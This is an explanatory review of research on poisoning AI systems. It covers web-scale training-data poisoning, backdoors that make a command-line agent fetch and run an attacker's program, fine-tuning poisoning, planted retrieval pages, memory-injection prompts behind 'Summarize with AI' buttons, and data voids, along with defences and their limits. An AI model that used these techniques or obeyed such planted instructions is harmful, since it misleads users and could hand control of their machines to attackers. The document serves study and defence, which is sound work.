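In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten popular datasets for $60 a year or less. One dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it was released. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and in that time domains hosting about 0.1% of its images had expired and gone on sale for under $1,000 in total.

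To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In their own copy of another dataset, LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on the altered copy misidentified a picture of their choice 60% of the time.

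Poisoning Wikipedia takes a different method, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after someone corrects the live page. An attacker can therefore make the edit just before the article is copied. The English snapshots start on the 1st and 20th of each month and copy articles in a predictable order. For most articles, Carlini and colleagues could predict the time of copying to within about half an hour, and about a third of corrections took longer than an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles, and of up to 25% in one of the smaller languages. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that account blocks would probably keep a real attacker well below those figures.

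After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most widely used download tool. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. The researchers had suggested taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that editors could correct it first. They estimated that editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

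Comment sections are another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated comments through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for quality and language. The chance that a planted comment on a random page reaches the training set is therefore

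0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 successful posts, which a spam program could easily make. However, real sites may block automated comments, and Graf and colleagues didn't test that because they chose not to post on live sites. The same method also ruled out advertisements as a way to poison text, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

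### A share of the data or a fixed number of documents

Earlier experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the data, and three of the four kinds of attack they tested still had a measurable effect after the model's later training. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish, needed only 0.001%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% is 260 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 long novels.

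Souly and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested whether the share of poisoned data was the right measure. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

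To test a model, they gave it the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it. If every token had a 1 in 50 chance, the perplexity would be 50. Sensible text scores low and random text scores very high. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

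With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack didn't work. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
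| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though about one token in 29,000 was poisoned in the smallest model's training data and about one in 620,000 in the largest model's. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest model should have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

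The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. The researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. In fine-tuning, when the number of poisoned examples was fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

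Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same while a larger training set draws on more pages that an attacker could have written. This follows if developers get their extra data from the open web, but less clearly if they buy it from publishers or generate it themselves.

The backdoor in the experiment made models produce gibberish, which does little harm and is simple to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated routine for stealing data. The researchers who ran the experiment tested the backdoor straight after pretraining, before later stages that might weaken it, and they say that more complex behaviours may need more data. They also put the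 documents directly into the training set, whereas an attacker's documents would have to get past filters that remove text much less strange than several hundred random tokens.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues tested a much more harmful attack. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that work through a computer's command line. The poison was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Since the attacker could replace that program at any time, the backdoor would give lasting control over the victim's machine.

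One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, as in prompt injection. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything once the model was in use.

The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. Others looked like forum answers, manuals or notes on a software update, and stated that the command belonged with the trigger. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and the file-path trigger, plain statements led the largest agent to produce the command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites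 a habit of replying in a certain way but not a false belief. The plain statements are also harder to spot when filtering the data.

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. On a single try, it did so 50.9% of the time, which is still extremely high for a command that gives a stranger control of a computer. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% within 32 tries and 1.8% on a single try.

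A harmful backdoor can get from web text into a finished agent, at least a small one. But 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. In the five runs with 250 documents, the agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced it at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of single tries.

Comparing document counts exaggerates the gap a little, because these documents were about 200 tokens each, much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues. The 2,500 documents produced a harmful backdoor that barely worked, even though they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish.

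It is also unclear whether a fixed number of documents has a fixed effect for this kind of behaviour. In three runs with the rare string, each model's training set was roughly the standard size for that model and included 50,000 poisoned documents. The success rates within 32 tries were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The rates should have been similar if only the number of documents mattered, or fallen steadily with model size if the poisoned share mattered most, since larger models had larger training sets. But each figure comes from a single run, and chance has a large effect here. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

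More worryingly, larger models seem easier to poison. When all three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues expect leading models, which are far larger than any they could afford to train, to be at least as vulnerable. Nobody has shown this by pretraining a model of that size, and the trend may not continue.

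### Whether later training removes the poison

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning almost unchanged. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a less durable one. The researchers poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that included the trigger. After preference training on clean data, the trigger no longer made a difference.

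Both groups drew their preference data from the same public collection of conversations about harmful requests. A likely explanation for the different results is that this data trains a model in refusing, which the 90 examples had corrupted, but not in running commands. If so, later training removes a backdoor when it happens to cover the behaviour the attacker chose, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't count on this.

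Graf and colleagues tested poisoned data without a trigger. Their simulated comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and made up 0.1% of the training tokens. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the preference was only 2.6 percentage points higher than in a clean model. Smaller models kept more of the bias, the reverse of the trend for the harmful command. A preference for a car company may be easier to remove because it affects ordinary conversation, which fine-tuning covers, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears. Neither study varied the trigger and the behaviour separately, so this remains a guess.

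### Poison in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets contain thousands of examples, compared with billions of pages for pretraining, and developers choose them more carefully. An attacker would usually need access to a contractor or supplier, or would have to publish a dataset that developers decide to use. Two studies support the idea that poisoning a model at this stage takes a fixed number of examples, whatever the size of the set, but they disagree about the number. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that about 50 poisoned examples made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger word, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden requests to use a tool, counted a backdoor as installed only if it worked at least 90% of the time. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, none reached that level with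 fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half of the set. Reaching it became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

The number needed depends on the behaviour and on the standard for success, so neither 50 nor 250 is a general threshold. In some cases, the result depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned rather than the number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer questions briefly. They deleted every answer that revealed the preference and trained other models on the rest. These models often named the target when asked about their favourites. In this experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is the same share.

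The trigger may again explain why extra clean data dilutes a poisoned general preference but not a rule that applies only when a trigger appears. Every clean answer moves the general preference back towards normal, but clean examples without the trigger don't contradict the rule.

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. But another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

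Their explanation uses a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the German habit is

*a* × (the task is a number list) + *b* × (the user is Michael).

In the poisoned lists both conditions are always true, so the data fix only the sum *a* + *b*. Training tends to link the habit to the task, so the habit doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without Michael or the habit, which pushes *a* towards zero, so *b* has to account for the German. The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect. But a developer could train a test model on a suspicious batch alone, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after adding that batch to the rest of the data.

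### What each defence misses

Developers can check the provenance of training data and favor sources they have reason to trust. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, or stripping comments out before training. This would stop much of the easiest poisoning, but it would also discard useful text. A good reputation also doesn't guarantee trustworthy content, whether the source is Wikipedia or one of the many expired domains that were once well regarded.

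Downloaders can catch every changed file by rejecting any that doesn't match its hash, but this doesn't help if the file was already poisoned when someone computed the hash. It also discards a lot of harmless data. When Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures.

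Deduplication removes repeated documents, but in Graf and colleagues' simulation it had no effect on how many planted comments survived. The researchers compared whole pages, and pages with different articles don't match even if they contain the same comment. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poison on thousands of topics in dozens of styles, so it contained few copies.

Quality filters catch more, and are the best reason to think the gibberish attack would be hard to carry out in practice. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues report that rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. A filter that looks for strange text is unlikely to catch poison written as a clear sentence in a plausible manual. If a few hundred or a few thousand documents are enough to change a model, an attacker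 can offset a filter that removes 95% of them by publishing 20 times as many.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences against their poisoning attack, and none reliably stopped it. They told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and had it remove suspicious examples. They also had a model paraphrase every answer. One of the examples used to promote affection for Britain asks what an API is and gives the answer "A software intermediary", which shows no visible sign of that affection. But their main experiments used entirely poisoned datasets, so the result applies best to a developer who takes a whole dataset from a hostile supplier.

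The remaining option is to search the finished model for triggers. One scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, has the model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat poisoned material it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. This kind of scanner depends on a fixed phrase that the model can recite, so it has much less to find when the trigger is a topic or a tone of voice.

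*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's parameters without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors it was tested on, but in none of 16 models from an attacker who had adapted to it. That attacker chose which parts of the model to train. Someone who publishes a tampered model can do this, but someone who only plants text on the web can't, so the failure matters less for web poisoning. However, the method's successes were on small models that had acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so they don't show that it would find a backdoor acquired in pretraining.

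Hu and colleagues think developers can't guarantee that training data is clean and should check an agent's actions before it takes them. The restrictions that limit the harm from an agent fooled by a hostile email would also limit the harm from one trained on a poisoned manual, but they wouldn't prevent slanted advice.

### Whether anyone has done it

No one has publicly confirmed a case of an outsider using web text to plant a backdoor in a deployed language model. Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for signs of the domain attack they had described. In one, they found a single suspicious domain, which belonged to a reseller who had replaced the images with advertisements. In the other, they found nothing that looked malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains with changed images. Those checks date from 2022 and cover only one method of attack. In the later studies, researchers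 poisoned models they had trained themselves.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because a working backdoor would show no sign until someone used the trigger, and most developers don't publish their training data. Propaganda published in bulk for models to learn is easier to look for, since it needs no trigger and anyone can question the model about it. Another reason to think backdoors are rare is that the attacker has to wait months for a new model, can't tell which documents got through the filters, and may find that later training has removed the effect. By contrast, an attacker can test a hostile email on their own assistant the same afternoon.

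## How planted documents change a searched answer

An attacker can plant false material where an assistant will search, without waiting for a developer to train a new model. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or a hidden command.

### What a planted text has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for changing an answer with planted text. The text must be among the *k* texts that the search returns for a question, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

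Many search systems rank texts by comparing embeddings, in this case of whole questions and passages instead of single tokens. The similarity score of a question *Q* and a text *T* is

*S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim( *f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*T*) ),

where *f*_Q and *f*_T produce the embeddings and Sim measures how close they are. A common choice for Sim is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The software then gives the model the *k* texts with the highest scores.

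Suppose *k* is 5 and each embedding has only two numbers, although real ones have hundreds. A user asks which of two skin medicines has fewer side effects, and the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The highest-scoring honest review, at (0.9, 0.4), scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.86, and four other honest texts score between 0.70 and 0.81. A seller then writes a page to match the question closely. Its embedding is (0.7, 0.7), so it scores 0.98, ranks first and displaces the lowest-scoring honest text. Each similar page the seller plants displaces another honest text.

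The last column of this table shows how often such a mix produced the attacker's answer when Zou and colleagues tested it on factual questions:

| Planted texts among the five | Honest texts left | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48% |
| 2 | 3 | 76% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

A planted text works less well if it only matches the question or only supports the attacker's answer. Texts that only repeated the question always reached the model but produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. False passages that the researchers had not matched to the question succeeded 69% of the time, because the search returned only about half of them. Five planted texts per question, each combining the question with a false passage, succeeded 97% of the time in a collection of 2.7 million texts. They changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so someone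 testing the system on other subjects would probably not notice the attack.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models dated from 2023, the test used 100 questions with short factual answers, and the system prompt told the model to answer from the texts it received. A model that repeated a planted claim was therefore partly following instructions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. But a single planted text can be enough, since the other retrieved texts may discuss the subject without answering the question.

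### Tests on research agents and live products

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict the wording of these searches, but the searches often lead to the same few pages. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17–23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

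For each topic, the researchers chose the public page that turned up most often and added about 13 words to its short search extract, recommending something fictitious. They altered the search results on the way to the agent, so nothing false appeared on the real web. One agent, asked to find Mexican restaurants near Austin, listed a fictitious restaurant among several real ones in its report.

| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the fake, if the page reached the agent | Report named the fake, all runs |
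|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, which correspond to the two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. Results also varied by subject. When the altered page reached the agent, a fake roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but a fake cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the altered page reached none of the agents, apparently because searches mostly returned sources that the public can't edit.

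All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without publishing falsehoods, but they did count those agents' citations. Publicly editable sites accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI's. This suggests that Gemini Deep Research is much more exposed to the attack, although pages an agent doesn't cite can also influence its answer.

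After an early draft of the paper came out, moderators of online forums about medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forums. The researchers then simulated the attack on 460 questions about such substances, most of which are poorly tested. In 10% of cases, the agent's report named a compound that doesn't exist.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test on ten live AI search services. The researchers invented ten harmless topics and published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. They then asked every service three questions about each topic daily for a week. The most successful kind of topic they describe was an abstract concept, for which about 35% of the 210 answers drew on the posts and six of the ten services were affected. Perplexity and the Chinese services Doubao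 and Yuanbao cited the planted posts most widely, while DeepSeek cited none. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four tools that search the English-language web picked up the concept but mostly did not pick up the other topics.

The test shows that a few free posts can reach live products within days. But the topics were invented, so the posts had no competition. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examines this situation. Displacing legitimate pages on a well-covered subject would be harder.

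*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as those impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Results were worst for smaller brands. Podqi didn't plant these shops, so the results reflect what real customers might encounter. It is unclear from the results whether the owners wrote their sites for assistants or just ran scam sites that rank well in search.

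### When optimisation becomes deception

Companies have long paid for search engine optimisation, which helps their pages rank higher. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or arranging online material so that AI assistants will retrieve, cite or recommend it. According to research that Zhang and colleagues summarise, authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics affect whether a page appears in an assistant's answer.

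Writing web pages to influence an assistant's answer is often harmless or even useful. A manufacturer that publishes clear test results gives an assistant better material. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) compares systems that rewrite a page to suit a model's preferences with attacks that hijack or poison its answer. Both made the page more visible. Rewriting left answer quality about the same or slightly better, while the attacks always lowered it.

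A good test of where optimisation becomes harmful is whether the reader gets a worse answer, but this test can miss dishonesty about who is speaking. Suppose a manufacturer's staff post its true test results on a forum while pretending to be satisfied customers. An answer that draws on those posts could be accurate and still give the false impression that independent buyers prefer the product. Inventing the test results would be a more obvious deception. In either case, the model may receive only a fluent paragraph with figures, much like one an honest customer could have written.

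GEO gives the owners of cheap, mass-produced websites another way to attract visitors. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly ad requests from low-quality AI-generated pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. These figures measure advertising activity, so they can't show how often assistants cited the pages.

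### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence an assistant's later answers without having to rank in a search. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. It found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to plant a lasting recommendation in an assistant's memory.

Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks for advice and no longer remembers clicking the button.

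The companies were all real businesses from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools whose makers advertise them as a way to get cited by AI, so a website owner may only need to install a plugin to adopt it.

Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't say how many users received biased advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft's opening story, about a finance chief who signs a bad contract on a poisoned assistant's advice, is hypothetical.

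This is prompt injection, since the link contains an instruction, but the usual defences may not help. A model trained to rank instructions by source gives the user's messages more authority than web pages, and here the stranger's text appears as the user's own message. The software could mark text from a link as untrusted, or ask the user before saving anything from it. Many assistants already let users inspect and delete saved memories, but users first have to suspect that something is wrong. Microsoft adds that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust comments strangers leave there.

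### Whether this is an attack or search spam

Security and marketing professionals tend to describe these practices differently. Underhill (2026) covers them as a security threat in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*. Virji (2026) describes a new "black-hat playbook" in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*; "black-hat" is the marketing trade's term for optimisation that breaks the rules. Microsoft compares memory poisoning both to manipulating search results and to adware, which forces advertisements on people.

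Whether people call a planted page an attack or spam affects what they expect from developers. Each successful attack points to a flaw that someone should fix. With spam, developers are expected to keep it rare, as search engines have done for decades by demoting bad pages without eliminating them all.

There are good reasons for the comparison with spam. Many assistants depend on search engines, so better ranking protects them too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an altered page had no effect if it didn't reach the agent. The large differences between products in both that study and Podqi's also suggest that selecting sources carefully can prevent many bad answers.

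But the comparison weakens once a planted text gets through. A page of search results shows several sites side by side, and a shopper can skip one that looks suspicious. An assistant combines its sources into one answer and may leave out those that disagree. In the Austin example, the assistant turned one line added to a Reddit result into a statement that the fake restaurant was "highly recommended". Landymore notes that chatbots present their responses as definitive and show little of how they reached them, and that people often trust them uncritically.

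Ranking systems also have difficulty with a false comment on a good page. The page may deserve its high rank for its other content, and the comment benefits from that rank. The potential harm is greater when an agent can act, because it may buy from the fake shop before the user has seen the shop's name. Controls like CaMeL's can restrict who receives a payment, but they don't prevent false recommendations.

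The spam comparison describes fairly well how planted texts reach an assistant, but it understates the harm they can do afterwards. An occasional bad restaurant tip is tolerable, but the same error rate would be unacceptable for medicine doses or bank transfers, and developers would have to treat those cases as security problems.

### Filtering the results

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts defences partly by when they act. Some control what enters the collection, others filter what the search returns, and others limit how much retrieved text can affect the answer. A company can control its own document collection, but an assistant that searches the open web has to rely mainly on the last two kinds.

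Simple defenses perform badly. In tests by Zou and colleagues, removing exact duplicates changed nothing because the planted texts all differed. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack success rate only from 97% to 87%. When the search returned 50 texts, about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one set of questions.

Filtering out text with high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to a language model, can make things worse. Zhang and colleagues found that extracts with planted recommendations were slightly more fluent than ordinary ones, so such a filter would tend to remove genuine comments first. They also considered having a language model screen every extract written by the public. This would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, and the screening could discard honest comments that praise a product.

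### Answering from each source separately

A stronger approach is to stop one source from influencing how the model reads the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately from each passage and then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, the answer with the most votes wins. If an attacker can plant *k*′ passages, the result is guaranteed not to change when, among the honest passages that remain,

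votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > *k*′.

Suppose the search returns ten passages and two are planted. If the eight genuine passages give five votes for the correct answer, two for a wrong answer and one "don't know", the correct answer leads by three. It still wins by five votes to four if both planted passages support the wrong answer. But if the genuine votes split four to three, the two planted passages can make the wrong answer win by five to four.

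Written answers are harder to count because correct ones may use different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It then gives the model only the most common keywords to use in writing the final response. A planted passage can therefore add only one to a false name's count, however often it repeats the name.

In one test with one planted passage among ten, a version of RobustRAG built on the small model Mistral 7B was guaranteed to answer 38% of the questions correctly, whatever the attacker wrote in that passage. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for the undefended system. The defense did reduce accuracy on long biographies, and RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

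The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber planted ones, and it no longer held when five of the ten passages were planted. Xiang and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results in a web search. This assumption is reasonable for a popular subject, but much less so for an obscure medicine.

Several passages that agree may all come from one source. If an assistant sides with the majority of passages, a falsehood that one person posts on three websites counts three times, and so does an honest mistake that two other sites have copied. If a medicine's safety warning is new, older pages that lack it may outnumber those that include it.

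Many questions don't suit a vote. A comparison may need one fact from each of two pages, so neither page is enough alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such a question into smaller ones, but they tested only questions that need a single step. Voting can also fail for recommendations. Ten honest guides to Austin might name ten different restaurants, and a rule that keeps only what several guides mention would discard a good place that only one critic had found.

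### Weighing sources by reputation

A vote among sources can work better if reliable ones get more weight, so that a medicines regulator counts for more than ten content farms. Before writing the answer, the model in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) labels each search result as evidence, as a fallback only, or as excluded.

The model chooses the label using the text of the search result and a library of lessons from earlier cases. This may catch familiar tricks, but a planted page could get a good label by imitating a reliable source, which is what much GEO advice explains how to do. Judging a page by the website's name avoids that problem, but strangers can post comments on a trusted site or buy its domain when it expires, as they can to plant text in training data. An honest new site also has no reputation yet.

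Developers can also exclude publicly editable sites altogether. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. They conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but scores fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scale doesn't capture the value of personal experience, which is plausible for questions about restaurants or cancelling a broadband contract. For questions about medicines or investments, their figures are a reason to block such sites until someone measures a larger loss. Blocking them wouldn't stop a seller from publishing falsehoods on its own website.

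### Showing the sources

Citations are a weak defence against planted text because the planted text can be the cited source. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time the search returned it. In a real attack, a user who checked the citation would find the recommendation in a genuine Reddit thread, and might trust it more as a result.

When a recommendation rests on one anonymous comment, an assistant could say so, give the comment's date, and show which other sources disagree. A user could then judge the claim without reading the whole thread. The assistant would still have to recognise when several posts come from the same person, which an attacker with many accounts can make difficult. These details also come too late if the assistant has already placed an order.

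## Data voids and the dispute over Russian propaganda in chatbots

Planted text works best on subjects where few reliable pages compete with it. Some researchers think this lack of competition explains why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. Others think a Russian network is deliberately feeding propaganda to the chatbots.

### Five kinds of data void

The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's report on search engines describes five kinds of data void:

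| Kind of void | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reporters have published anything reliable about it | Sutherland Springs, the small Texas town where a gunman attacked a church in 2017 |
| Strategic new terms | Someone coins a phrase, fills the web with pages about it, then gets the public to search for it | "Crisis actor", which conspiracy theorists use to claim that victims of mass shootings are performers |
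| Outdated terms | Reliable writers drop a word that some people still search for | A name for an illness that doctors no longer use |
| Fragmented concepts | Different groups use different words for the same thing, so they find different pages | "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" |
| Problematic queries | Few reliable writers answer a loaded question in the words people type | Whether the Holocaust happened |

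Only strategic new terms require a manipulator.

Chatbots that search the web run into the same voids. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 AI models on false claims that spread in June 2025. It recorded a 40% failure rate, counting refusals to answer as failures. It also noted that reliable information was often scarce or late.

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a data void around an invented person. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military command said it had no such instructor. Until then, the name had been linked only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search would have found little to contradict the report. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

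Data voids can also exist in particular languages. Sadeghi, who works at NewsGuard, points to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite a Russian propaganda network in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where they have fewer reliable sources to retrieve.

### One page, one confident answer

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain made up a ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists and published it on his own little-visited website, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. His page was the only source on the subject. It cited a nonexistent contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first, ahead of some real colleagues, who had given permission, and some fictitious ones. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact.

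On a page of search results, readers could have seen that the claim came from Germain's own website and discounted it. An assistant may link to the source, but Germain says few people open these links, so most readers never learn that a confident answer comes from one biased page.

Other people are also less likely to catch a chatbot's false answer because, as Sadeghi points out, the chatbot gives it in a private conversation, whereas anyone can report or rebut a false post on social media. Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support dubious claims, which adds to the web pages that seem to confirm those claims.

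A Business Insider reporter later tried to take Germain's title with a page about a different contest, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim. The BBC article said the claim was untrue, but it may still have helped to keep the hoax going.

Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. But when his interviewer at Scientific American searched for the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping, Google's AI summary repeated another of his made-up claims, including the names of officers who don't exist.

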